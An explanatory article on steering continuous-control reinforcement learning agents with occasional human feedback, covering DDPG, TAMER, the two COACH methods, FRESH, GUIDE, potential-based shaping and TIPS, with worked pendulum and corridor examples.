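# Steering reinforcement learning agents with occasional human feedback while the agent stays in control

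## Continuous control and the ways a person can guide it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It observes the situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. In continuous control the actions are real numbers, such as the torque on a robot's joint or the angle of a steering wheel, whereas a chess program picks from a list of legal moves. Continuous-control agents can become quicker and more precise than a human operator, but they start with no knowledge of the task and usually need a lot of practice. Someone watching the early attempts can often see roughly what is going wrong. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea of a program that takes advice from such a person to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959. In the version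 built for robots and vehicles, a person (the teacher) watches the agent and occasionally sends a small signal such as "more", "less", "good" or "bad", while the agent goes on choosing its own actions.

### A pendulum as a learning problem

In the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a simulated task that researchers use to compare learning programs, a pendulum hangs from a fixed point and the agent can apply any torque between −2 and 2. The agent must swing the pendulum up and hold it upright. The motor is too weak to lift it from the bottom in one push, so the agent has to rock it back and forth to build up speed.

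The agent observes a state made up of the two coordinates of the pendulum's tip and its angular velocity. The state includes velocity because position alone does not show whether the pendulum is rising or falling, and the right torque differs between the two. Together, the three numbers give the agent everything about the past that affects what happens next. A problem with that property is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a (possibly random) rule for which state follows which, a reward function and a discount rate.

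The reward at each step is

r = −(θ² + 0.1 × velocity² + 0.001 × torque²),

where θ is the angle from upright in radians. The best possible value is 0 and the worst about −16.3. A pendulum that hangs motionless earns about −9.9 per step, or roughly −1,970 over an episode, which lasts 200 steps.

The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

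R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount rate. At a common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away gets about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

The pendulum shows why an agent needs Q-values as well as rewards. Passing through the bottom at a velocity of 5 earns a reward of about −12.4, which is worse than hanging there motionless. Building up speed therefore looks like a mistake if the agent considers only the next reward. Its Q-value can still be high, because the speed carries the pendulum towards the top.

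### Why blind exploration costs so much

An untrained agent can only try actions more or less at random, and with continuous actions there are far too many to try. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints. If each joint has only three settings (back, nothing, forward), the arm has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions at every instant. With ten settings per joint, it has ten million. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) notes that the need for training data grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions, and that detailed models of the human hand have 20 to 25 of them. Three settings for each of 20 joints give about 3.5 billion combinations.

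The pendulum has just one torque to control, but swinging it up is still hard to learn because it takes a long run of well-timed pushes, and random pushes mostly cancel out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019), the Delft paper that introduced the feedback method PPMP, reports that an unaided agent needed around 200 episodes, or some 40,000 torques, to learn a good pendulum policy. The same agent did worse on the paper's two other tasks. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) puts the number of samples for basic methods in general in the millions. In a simulator, collecting samples takes computing time. On a physical robot, every sample takes real time and wears the machine, and some of the random actions are dangerous.

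### Actor-critic learning, step by step

The unaided agent in the Delft experiments was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the algorithm that Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2015. It answers a difficulty specific to continuous actions. With a short list of actions, an agent can estimate the Q-value of each and take the highest. With a continuous range it would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is too slow. DDPG therefore trains two neural networks: an actor, μ, that outputs an action directly, and a critic, Q, that estimates the Q-value of a state and an action together. At each time step the following happens:

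1. The actor reads the state and proposes a torque, say 0.4.
2. The program adds random noise, so that the pendulum might actually receive 0.9. The noise drifts slowly instead of jumping about, since a heavy object barely responds to pushes that reverse at every step.
3. The program stores the state, the executed torque, the reward and the next state together as one transition in the replay buffer, a large store of past experience.
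4. It draws a small random batch from the buffer (64 transitions is typical) and computes a target for each: y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), where s′ is the next state and Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the two networks.
5. It adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and y.
6. It adjusts the actor. For each state in the batch it works out how the critic's estimate would change if the actor's torque were slightly larger, and shifts the actor's weights so that the torque moves in the direction of increase.

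To illustrate the fourth and fifth steps with invented numbers, suppose a stored reward is −9.9 and the copies estimate the value of the next state at −400. The target is then −9.9 + 0.99 × (−400) = −405.9. If the critic's current estimate is −450, it is too low, and the update raises it. Because the critic learns partly from its own earlier estimates, its estimates can diverge. The slow copies are meant to prevent this, and when Lillicrap and colleagues removed them, learning was very poor in many tasks.

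In the sixth step, the actor receives a slope from the critic, which indicates whether to apply more or less torque in a given state. A teacher who presses "more" also indicates the direction, but not the size of the slope. Early in training, the critic has learned so little that its slopes are close to meaningless, while the teacher already has a good rough sense of the right direction.

*Res-HIL* (2026), a system for teaching dexterous robot manipulation, still follows the basic training procedure of DDPG, which is more than a decade old. It stores transitions in a replay buffer, samples batches from it, and updates the critics, then the actor, then the slowly changing target copies. The main differences are that its actor learns only an adjustment to a fixed, pretrained policy, and that transitions in which a person intervened also go into a second buffer.

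### Why a corrected action can serve as training data

The target y depends on the reward that followed the executed torque and the value of the next state, but not on who or what chose the torque. If the actor proposed 0.4, the teacher pressed "more" and the pendulum received 1.2, the stored transition correctly records what a torque of 1.2 does in that state, and the critic can learn from it as well as from any other transition. This is off-policy learning, in which the agent improves its policy using actions that the policy did not choose. DDPG already relies on it, because it learns from noisy actions and old transitions that differ from what the current policy would do.

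Other families of algorithm are less suited to this kind of guidance. REINFORCE, a classic method without a critic, runs the current policy for an episode and makes its actions more probable in proportion to the return that followed. The calculation assumes that the actions came from that policy, which isn't true if a person keeps shifting them. Scholten and colleagues chose an off-policy actor-critic by elimination, because methods with only a critic suit short lists of actions and methods with only an actor need on-policy data.

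In this scheme, a correction affects the actor only through the critic, which is trained on the results of applying the corrected torque. The actor doesn't copy the torque directly. If a torque of 1.2 makes the pendulum overshoot, the critic's estimate for 1.2 falls, and the actor learns to avoid the torque the teacher asked for. The teacher is therefore suggesting an action to try, which is then judged by the reward it produces.

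*ReF-HIL* (2026) objects to systems that treat human corrections only as replay data, because a transition records what happened after a correction but not that a person wanted the change. It adds that a critic can keep undervaluing the human's action even after training that ranks it above the agent's.

### The ladder of human input

People can tell an agent much more than "more" or "less". Najar and Chetouani arrange the options along what they call the exploration-control spectrum. At one end the agent learns alone from its reward. Towards the other, each signal carries more information about the right behaviour and gives the person more control, at the cost of more work. Four rungs matter for continuous control:

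- Evaluative feedback: the teacher watches a swing and presses "good" or "bad". The agent learns how it did and still has to find out what would have been better.
- Relative correction: the teacher presses "more" or "less" torque. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) defines this as the direction of the best action from the current one, with no magnitude, and reports that it takes less mental effort than demonstrating.
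- Takeover: the teacher grabs a joystick and supplies the torque for one or more steps. Papers also call this an intervention or an absolute correction. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a prominent example, and trains on such corrections by reinforcement learning.
- Full demonstration: the teacher performs the whole swing-up and the agent learns from the recording.

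A correction can give the agent more information than an evaluation, even though both are a single press of one of two buttons. Suppose the agent can apply torques from −2 to 2 and has just tried 0.5. "Bad" counts against 0.5 and perhaps nearby values, while "more" rules out everything from −2 to 0.5. Scholten's master's thesis of the same title as the Delft paper (2019) makes the general point that a correction prunes a region of the search space, while an evaluation concerns a single point. The advantage depends on the teacher knowing which way to go, which is easy enough with one torque and a visible pendulum. With seven joint torques, a teacher may see that the arm is moving badly but not know which joint is responsible.

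*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) observes that people who could never demonstrate a task can typically still recognise good behaviour. This is a reason to keep the least demanding form of guidance, in which a person only judges what the agent does. The judgement can be a simple comparison. In the experiments in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), people looked at two states and clicked on the one closer to the goal, or skipped the pair if they could not decide. They supplied 20 labels for every 50 attempts, and the agent could continue training when no labels came.

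### Steering without taking over

Najar and Chetouani draw the line between advising an agent and controlling it at demonstration. A demonstrator controls the execution of the task as well as the learning, whereas a robot that receives an instruction remains free to carry it out or not. When a teacher sends occasional signals to a moving machine, the agent stays in control if it still proposes every action and follows its own policy whenever the teacher is silent.

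Evaluative feedback meets both conditions because it arrives after the action and changes only what the agent learns. Takeover fails the first condition while it lasts. Relative corrections fall in between. In PPMP, a correction shifts the agent's proposed action up or down before the motor receives it, so the proposal still affects what the motor does. When the teacher gives no correction, the agent goes back to its own policy. However, PPMP also trains a network to predict corrected actions, and the agent may use one of these predictions if its critic rates it above the actor's proposal. A correction from ten minutes ago can therefore still affect the pendulum's motion. It seems fair to count this as the agent's own policy in a broad sense, since no live signal is involved and the agent's critic makes the choice.

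*Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space* (Jauhri, Celemin and Kober, 2020) presents a harder case, TIPS. The teacher asks for a change in the state, such as moving the tip further left. The agent uses a learned dynamics model to search for the action predicted to come closest to the requested state, and executes it immediately. Without feedback, the agent follows its policy, so TIPS meets the second condition. It meets the first only loosely, because although the agent works out the torque itself, its policy has no influence on the action at that step.

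The conditions also don't limit how far a correction can move the action. A correction that shifts the action from −2 to 2 would meet the first condition, even though the teacher would effectively be in control.

### What "feedback on observed states" can mean

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes each piece of feedback as a measured value, such as a button press, together with the target it refers to. The phrase "binary feedback on observed states" fits several different systems because the target is ambiguous.

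In PPMP, the person watches the sequence of states and then signals whether the action should use more torque or less. Other systems let the person give feedback on the state itself. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a method tested on Atari games, lets people label both states and actions in recorded play. An action label is a local judgment of whether the move was good in that state, however bad the state, and a state label is a global judgment of how much reward is within reach from there. For example, when a pendulum hangs at the bottom while the motor starts a well-timed swing, the state is bad but the action is good. A single "bad" from the teacher would then have opposite implications for the next attempt depending on whether it referred to the state or the action.

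State labels are evaluative feedback and are still used. In *EvoHIL* (2026), a robot-learning system, a classifier judges from images whether the task has succeeded. Its output serves as the reward, and people's confirmations keep it up to date. TIPS adds a third reading, in which the signal tells the agent to raise or lower one coordinate of the state. PPMP's and TIPS's signals both take the values −1, 0 and +1, so they can't be told apart by the format of the data.

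### Obeying promptly and leaving room to improve

Scholten and colleagues argue that every correction should visibly change the agent's action, because otherwise the person would grow frustrated and the information in the correction would be lost. They also want the agent to optimise independently of past feedback late in training, because a computer has better precision and reaction time than the person advising it. Scholten's thesis sketches hypothetical learning curves for the two, in which the human performs decently from the first try and levels off, while the agent starts far lower and ends higher.

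An agent can do a task better than its teacher can by hand without being free to act against the teacher's advice. Jauhri and colleagues had novices both control simulated tasks by keyboard and train agents with TIPS by correcting them, in an order that varied from person to person. The corrected agents outperformed the novices' own keyboard control, even though TIPS does not learn from the task's reward, because watching and correcting was easier than doing the task. But nothing in this training pushes the agent beyond what the teacher would ask for. To go further, it needs a reward of its own and permission to act on that reward against advice.

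The two aims hardly conflict early in training, when almost any advice is better than the agent's own policy, but they do later. Suppose a well-trained agent begins to brake as the pendulum nears the top. The teacher, reacting a fraction of a second late, sees the pendulum slowing down and presses "more". If the agent follows this advice, the pendulum overshoots and falls. If the agent ignores it, the pendulum balances, but the teacher sees that the button had no effect and may not bother to press it the next time the agent is wrong.

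## What a good-or-bad signal says about an action or a state

Suppose the pendulum agent applies a torque of 0.9 and the teacher presses "good". Before the agent can learn from this signal, its designer has to decide what the signal means. It could be a rating that the agent should learn to predict, a comparison with what the agent usually does in that state, or extra reward added to the task's own. Each interpretation leads to a different learning rule, and these rules fail in different ways.

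### Predicting the verdict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treated the press as something to predict. Their method, TAMER, keeps a feedback model Ĥ(s, a), which estimates the number the teacher would give for action a in state s. When a signal h arrives, the program moves the estimate towards it:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a)),

where α is a small step size. In practice the program adjusts the weights of a model, so the estimates for similar states shift too. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest Ĥ in its current state. If the teacher sends nothing, the model stays as it is, because a silent teacher may have stopped paying attention.

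Under this rule, the agent picks the action it predicts the teacher will approve of most now, ignoring task reward and any later approval. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because an attentive teacher has already considered the consequences. Someone who understands the swing-up will praise a fast pass through the bottom despite its poor immediate reward, so Ĥ can serve much the same purpose as Q-values in an ordinary agent. The rule also produces exploration without random noise, since repeated "bad" signals lower an action's estimate until another action has a higher one. It works less well for actions whose value the teacher doesn't know.

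Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best competing methods had learned nothing by then, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock between two hills to build up speed, much like the pendulum. On average, the TAMER agents beat a well-tuned reinforcement learning agent for the first five episodes, and then the other agent caught up. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent that learns only from its teacher, since it starts fast but then has nothing else to improve on.

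Finding the action with the highest Ĥ is easy when there are only a few actions. It is harder with continuous torques, but DDPG solves the same search problem by training an actor to raise Q, and an actor can be trained to raise Ĥ instead.

### Comparing with what the agent usually does

TAMER works best if the teacher gives the same action the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. The dog actually followed a script. Depending on the group, it spent the first two episodes walking straight through the green squares ("bad"), taking a detour around them ("alright") or taking the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third episode, every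 dog took the detour. The experimenters compared the groups' ratings of the first step of that episode, on a scale from −50 to 50.

People who had watched a bad dog gave the step an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had watched an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had watched a good dog. The same step therefore earned mild praise or clear disapproval depending on what the dog had done before.

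MacGlashan and colleagues proposed reading such feedback as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent simply follows its policy. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the agent's usual choice, even if a much better one exists. Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses a policy that assigns each action a probability π(s, a), and changes the policy's weights θ after each signal f:

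θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here ∇π(s, a) is the direction of weight change that makes the action more probable. The teacher supplies f, replacing the critic in an ordinary actor-critic method.

The pendulum shows how much depends on this reading. Suppose the policy draws torques from a bell curve with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.5. For the mean μ, the rule becomes

μ ← μ + α f (a − μ) / 0.5².

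With α = 0.05 and a torque of 0.9, "good" (f = 1) raises the mean from 0.4 to 0.5, and "bad" (f = −1) lowers it to 0.3. If the right torque is 1.5, a teacher who compares 0.9 with the right torque presses "bad", which moves the mean further from 1.5. But a teacher who compares 0.9 with the agent's usual torque of 0.4 presses "good", because 0.9 is closer to 1.5, and the mean moves in the right direction.

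The dog experiment supports this reading only in part. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, it does no better or worse than its policy, so the advantage is zero. A dog that switches from the shortest route to the detour should get the harshest rating. The average ratings were reversed, although the two groups did not differ significantly. It seems safer to conclude that people are more lenient with a poor learner than to conclude that their ratings approximate an advantage.

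The advantage reading does explain why it is useful for teachers to taper off their praise. As the agent comes to choose a praised action every time, the advantage of that action shrinks to zero, so the teacher can stop praising it. TAMER can go wrong when praise tapers off. In a test with a wheeled robot, the trainer taught a TAMER agent to stay still near a ball by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, which added up to a large reward. Later the trainer pressed "good" only once for staying still. That was less than the model had predicted, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for driving forward, and the robot drove off. With Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, any positive signal makes the action more likely. The robot learned five behaviours with that method, each in under two minutes, and three with TAMER. However, one of the researchers did the training and used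 the tapering strategies that the method was built for.

The method of MacGlashan and colleagues shares the acronym COACH with an unrelated method, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, in which teachers signal "more" or "less" of an action. The neural-network versions also have similar names. Deep COACH extends the method of MacGlashan and colleagues, and D-COACH extends the corrective one.

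### Turning labels into extra reward

An agent that has a task reward can also treat a label as a bonus. FRESH does this with people's labels on states and actions in recorded Atari games. Xiao and colleagues let the person slow a replay down, answer "not sure" or skip the rest of it. A feedback model learned to predict these labels. It had ten output branches for actions and ten for states, each trained on a different random subset of the labels, and the program took disagreement among the branches as a sign of low confidence. The agent then learned from the reward

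r = r_env + λ_a r_a + λ_s r_s,

where r_env is the game's own reward. The action bonus r_a is 1 if the agent took the action that the model predicts is best and the model is confident enough, and 0 otherwise. The state bonus r_s is 1 if the model confidently predicts that the next state is good. The weights were λ_a = 0.2 and λ_s = 0.1.

In Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert, while a standard agent without human help reached 70.5. In Skiing, FRESH matched the expert. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that learns from human feedback instead of the game's reward, had already scored about 180 in Bowling, so the game's reward may have added little to FRESH's score there.

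Both games have discrete actions, four in Bowling and three in Skiing, and the method depends on this. The feedback model outputs one probability per action, and the agent gets the action bonus only if its action exactly matches the predicted best one, which a continuous torque would almost never do. The state bonus could carry over to continuous control unchanged, but in Bowling, state labels alone did not produce a high score, while action labels alone did nearly as well as both together. FRESH is therefore weak evidence about robots, because the action bonus, its more promising part, doesn't transfer to continuous control.

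### How praise can pay for going in circles

Adding praise to the reward has a more general problem. Take a corridor with the goal five steps away, where reaching the goal ends the episode. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the goal and says nothing about steps back. With a discount rate of 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9.

An agent that steps forward, steps back and repeats this forever earns

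1 + 0 + 0.99² + 0 + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3.

If this praise is the agent's only reward, the agent earns the highest return by never reaching the goal. The teacher can fix this particular loop by giving −1 for each step back, which cuts the value of pacing to about 0.5. But people tend to reward more than they punish, and Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, trace what they call the "positive circuits" problem to this bias.

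One remedy is to make the agent give less weight to future reward. At a discount rate of 0.5, walking to the goal is worth 1.94 and pacing only 1.33. TAMER uses a discount rate of 0, so it ignores future reward entirely. Knox and Stone found that most earlier projects had used rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for human reward, while rates below 0.9 are rare for programmed rewards. The drawback is that the teacher has to consider the long-term effects of actions on the agent's behalf.

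Knox and Stone also tried removing the end of the episode, so that an agent that reaches the goal starts again and can keep earning praise. In several user studies, agents trained this way learned well from human reward while giving weight to rewards far in the future. The problem came back when the agent mostly updated its estimates for states near its current one, which they expect to be necessary in more complex tasks.

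### Shaping that cancels out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a different answer in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent a bonus for each change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. When the bonuses are summed with discounting, every state's potential cancels except the starting one. An agent that starts at distance 5 therefore earns a total bonus of 5 whether it walks straight to the goal or paces forever. The bonus can't change which policy is best, so the task's own reward decides. It can still speed up learning, because the agent gets a hint at every step.

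The guarantee comes with several requirements:

- The agent needs a task reward. With the bonus alone, every policy from a given start would tie.
- The potential must depend only on the state. A teacher's "good state" could supply it, but "good action" could not, at least in this basic form.
- The bonus must use the agent's own discount rate, and states that end an episode must have a potential of zero.
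- The potential has to stay fixed during learning, unless the program accounts for the changes. A feedback model that retrains on new labels keeps changing it.

Xiao and colleagues suggest converting their feedback model's output into a potential in future work. In FRESH they used a cruder fix, penalizing the agent whenever the state barely changed between steps. This penalizes an agent that is stuck in place, but probably not one that walks in a wider circle.

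Potential-based shaping also prevents the teacher from changing which policy is best. If the task's reward ignores how close a robot arm passes to a glass, a teacher whose feedback enters only through a potential can't make it optimal for the arm to keep farther away. A teacher who wants to change the goal has to use another kind of signal, which can also distort the goal.

### Continuous ratings from fifty people

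In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) added human ratings directly to the task reward, without using a potential. They recruited 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or the algorithms. Each person watched an agent and hovered a mouse over a scale to show how well it was doing, which gave the program a rating at every step. The agent learned with DDPG, and its actions were continuous: three numbers for each roll in a bowling game, or the coordinates of its next destination in two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching a fleeing opponent.

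The person rated the agent for ten minutes, then a network that had been learning to predict their ratings took over for another ten.

The ratings made little difference in bowling, but in the mazes the guided agents reached success rates up to 30% higher than DDPG alone and matched its performance in half the training time. They also uncovered the maze faster early in training. Zhang and colleagues also built a continuous version of Deep TAMER, with an actor that learns to raise the predicted rating. The average GUIDE agent beat it by up to 40 percentage points in the mazes. It's hard to say how much of this gap comes from treating ratings as reward, because the Deep TAMER agent had no access to the task reward and its trainers gave discrete ratings.

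The maze tasks also gave the agents little chance to gain reward by going in circles, because episodes lasted at most 15 seconds and every step carried a one-point penalty. A long task without a time penalty would be a harder test.

The learned substitute for the person relies on the assumption that a rating depends only on the state and the action, but the virtual dog experiment suggests otherwise. A network trained on ratings of an agent's clumsy early attempts may keep giving high ratings to moves that the person would by now consider mediocre. Zhang and colleagues assessed the substitute mainly by inspecting its predictions on new episodes, which can't show whether this happens.

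### Reading errors from brain signals

A teacher may be able to give feedback without pressing or moving anything. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and place it elsewhere without hitting nearby objects, ideally keeping a distance from them that a person would find comfortable. A decoder estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error, and the agent received a weighted reward of 1 − p, combined with rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

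In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with brain-signal feedback, compared with 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward and none with only the rewards for success and collisions. Kim calls the brain-signal results comparable to those with the hand-designed reward. That may be fair, given how widely the results varied between runs, but a gap of 15 percentage points is sizeable.

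Kim replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody watched the simulated arm. The study therefore shows that an agent can learn from a decoder that is right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but not that a person's brain would respond usefully to this arm passing too close to a bottle. The reward also has the bias that causes loops, because 1 − p is never negative. An arm that hovers harmlessly would collect close to the full amount at every step, so the reward for success has to be large enough to outweigh what the arm could collect by hovering.

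### Letting people choose only where to explore

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) avoids these problems by keeping people's judgements out of the reward altogether. The system uses their choices of which state is closer to the goal as follows:

1. A network, the goal selector, learns from the comparisons to estimate each state's distance to the goal.
2. The program picks a state that the agent has already visited. It chooses at random but favours states with a low estimated distance d, with probabilities proportional to exp(−αd). A larger α means more trust in the estimates.
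3. The agent travels to that state using its current policy, then acts at random for a while.
4. The program looks at where the agent went and treats the states it reached as if they had been its goals all along. The agent's actions become examples of how to reach those states, and the policy learns to imitate them.

Human judgement influences the agent only through the goal selector. If someone clicks on the wrong state, the agent may waste time exploring a useless corner, but its record of how it got there is still a valid example of reaching that state, though perhaps by a roundabout route. When the researchers added large amounts of noise to the labels, training took longer but still reached a solution. With a learned reward, the same errors could have created false peaks in the reward where the policy gets stuck.

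The system could therefore use labels from almost anyone. For a simulated kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries supplied 2,678 comparisons through a web page, and the agent learned better from these than from labels generated by a program. A physical robot that had first learned from five demonstrations needed about 130 labels over 20 hours of training (six or seven an hour) for a pick-and-place task. But the task must have a goal state that people can recognise, so the system suits placing an object on a shelf better than, say, walking smoothly.

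### Saying how the state should change

In TIPS, the teacher's signal about the state is a request for an immediate change. If s is the current state and h is the teacher's signal for a coordinate (−1, 0 or +1), the desired next state is

s_des = s + h × e,

where e is a step size that the designer sets for each coordinate. To find the action, the agent tries out a sample of candidates in its learned dynamics model f and takes the best:

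a = argmin ‖f(s, a) − s_des‖.

In one test by Jauhri and colleagues (2020), the agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints. The teacher only had to say which way the arm's tip should move, and didn't need to know which joint was at fault. If no action can produce the requested state in one step, the agent's search picks the action whose result is closest to it.

In 22 sets of trials across three tasks, novices trained agents with TIPS and with D-COACH, which asks for changes to the action rather than the state. Agents learned faster with TIPS when balancing a pole and moving an arm, and teachers rated the mental demand about 40% lower for the pole and 16% lower for the arm. TIPS had no such advantage in the third task, landing a spacecraft. People could steady the lander but struggled to bring it down, and they reported more frustration than with D-COACH. Errors in the dynamics model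 may have contributed, since they made the actions irregular in both the arm and lander tasks. TIPS also worked on a physical robot arm, which learned to drop a swinging ball into a cup after 60 episodes of 30 seconds each.

The search for an action needs many more samples as the number of joints grows. The arm and lander tasks used 500 samples for two action dimensions, or about 22 per dimension. Covering seven joints at the same density would take about 2.5 billion samples at every correction.

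## How large a change one correction makes

A teacher who presses "more" tells the agent which way to change its torque, but not how far. The press could mean that the torque should be 0.5 instead of 0.4, or 2 instead of −2. When an action has several dimensions, the signal h has one entry for each (−1, 0 or +1), and these values don't indicate the size of the change.

The size of a correction matters because a step in the right direction can still make the action worse if it is too large. Suppose the agent applies a torque of 0.4 and the right torque is 1, so the error is 0.6. A step of 1 overshoots to 1.4, which is still closer to the right torque than 0.4 was, but a step of 1.5 overshoots to 1.9, which is further away. In general, a step helps only if it is shorter than twice the error. The teacher may know roughly how large the error is, but a button press doesn't convey that.

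### A fixed step, scaled by past advice

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, the corrective one of the two methods called COACH, in 2015. The designer picks a constant e before training, and the program treats every press as if it had revealed an error of

error = h × e.

When the teacher presses a button just after seeing an action, COACH changes the policy rather than the action under way, so the agent acts differently when it next meets that state or a similar one. How much of e it applies depends on a feedback model H(s), which predicts from past presses what the teacher would advise in state s. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* that a teacher who wants a large change presses the same button repeatedly, which drives H towards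 1 or −1, while a teacher who is fine-tuning alternates between "more" and "less", which drives H towards zero. The absolute value of H is therefore a rough guide to the size of the change the teacher wants.

In the pseudocode that Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, give for COACH, the program updates H first and then uses the new value to scale the step. For a single state, ignoring the effect on similar states, the two updates are

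H ← H + β(h − H)

a ← a + |H| × h × e,

where β is the learning rate of the feedback model. Suppose the agent applies −1.5 in a state where the right torque is 1. The designer has chosen β = 0.3 and e = 2, and the teacher always presses the button that points towards the right torque.

| Press | H after the press | Change in torque | New torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| more | 0.30 | +0.60 | −0.90 |
| more | 0.51 | +1.02 | 0.12 |
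| more | 0.66 | +1.31 | 1.43 |
| less | 0.16 | −0.32 | 1.11 |
| less | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.74 |
| more | 0.17 | +0.34 | 1.07 |
| less | −0.18 | −0.36 | 0.71 |

The step more than doubles over the first three presses, then falls to a quarter of its size when the direction changes. After that the torque hovers around the right value without settling. If the presses strictly alternate in direction, |H| approaches β/(2 − β), which is about 0.18 here, so each press still moves the torque by about 0.35. A smaller β would allow finer adjustments but make the early steps grow more slowly. In practice the teacher would probably stop at 1.07.

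The first step is the smallest of the opening three, although the error is then at its largest. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, suspect that this is why COACH started slowly when they tested it on balancing a pole. The rule can also cancel a press. If H is 0.43 when the teacher first presses "less", the update takes it almost exactly to zero and the torque stays where it was. The version of COACH that Wout and colleagues describe adds a small constant to |H|, which keeps the step from falling to zero.

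Corrections of imprecise size can still lead to precise movements. Celemin and colleagues combined COACH with a reinforcement learning method and taught robot arms to write characters and to catch a ball in a cup. Depending on the task, the arms learned 4 to 40 times faster than without corrections. However, the learner also had a reward function, which could override bad corrections, so the speed-up is weak evidence that |H| picks good step sizes.

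D-COACH, the neural-network version, drops the scaling. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced D-COACH, calls e an "arbitrary magnitude". Each press produces a training label, the executed action plus h × e, and the network learns to output that label. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues explain that a buffer of past corrections replaces H, since replaying old corrections also changes the effect of new ones. But the label is only a step in the right direction and may not be the right action. If the agent applied a torque of −1 and received a correction of +1, the label is 0, even if the right torque is 1. Once the policy has improved to 0.8, training on that label again pulls it back toward 0. *From Action Labels to Sets* also points out this problem.

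### Larger steps where the agent is unsure

Wout and colleagues replaced the designer's constant with an estimate of uncertainty. Their method, Gaussian Process Coach, uses two Gaussian processes, which are models that predict a value from past examples and give a standard deviation with each prediction. The deviation is small near the examples and grows with distance from them. One model serves as the policy. The other predicts the teacher's feedback from both the state and the action, whereas H in COACH uses only the state.

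After a press, the new action for the state is

a_new = a + r × h, with r = σ_p(s) + σ_h(s, a) + c_r.

Here σ_p is the policy's uncertainty about the state, σ_h is the feedback model's uncertainty about this action in this state, and c_r is a small constant (0.01 or 0.02 in the pendulum tests) that keeps the step above zero. A Gaussian process would normally average the new action with the old one, which would cut the step by about half. To prevent this, the program deletes the most similar old example when it adds a new one for a familiar state.

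Wout and colleagues assume that the teacher first conveys the rough behaviour and later makes small refinements. The uncertainty, σ_h, is supposed to track this change separately in each state. They report that σ_h stays high while the teacher keeps pressing the same button and drops when the presses alternate. This resembles COACH, but the mechanism is different. The formula for a Gaussian process's uncertainty uses the locations of past examples but not their values, so it doesn't distinguish a "more" press from a "less" press. σ_h stays high because repeated presses in one direction move the action to torques the teacher hasn't yet commented on, and it drops because alternating presses return the action to torques that already have feedback.

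Suppose σ_h is 1 where there is no feedback, the model's length-scale (roughly, how far an example's influence reaches) is 0.5, and the teacher has made one correction in this state. Then σ_h is 0.20 at a torque 0.1 units away from the corrected one, and 0.99 at a torque 1 unit away. The sum awkwardly combines σ_p, which measures uncertainty about a torque, with σ_h, which measures uncertainty about a button press, so the designer still affects the step size by choosing the scale of each model.

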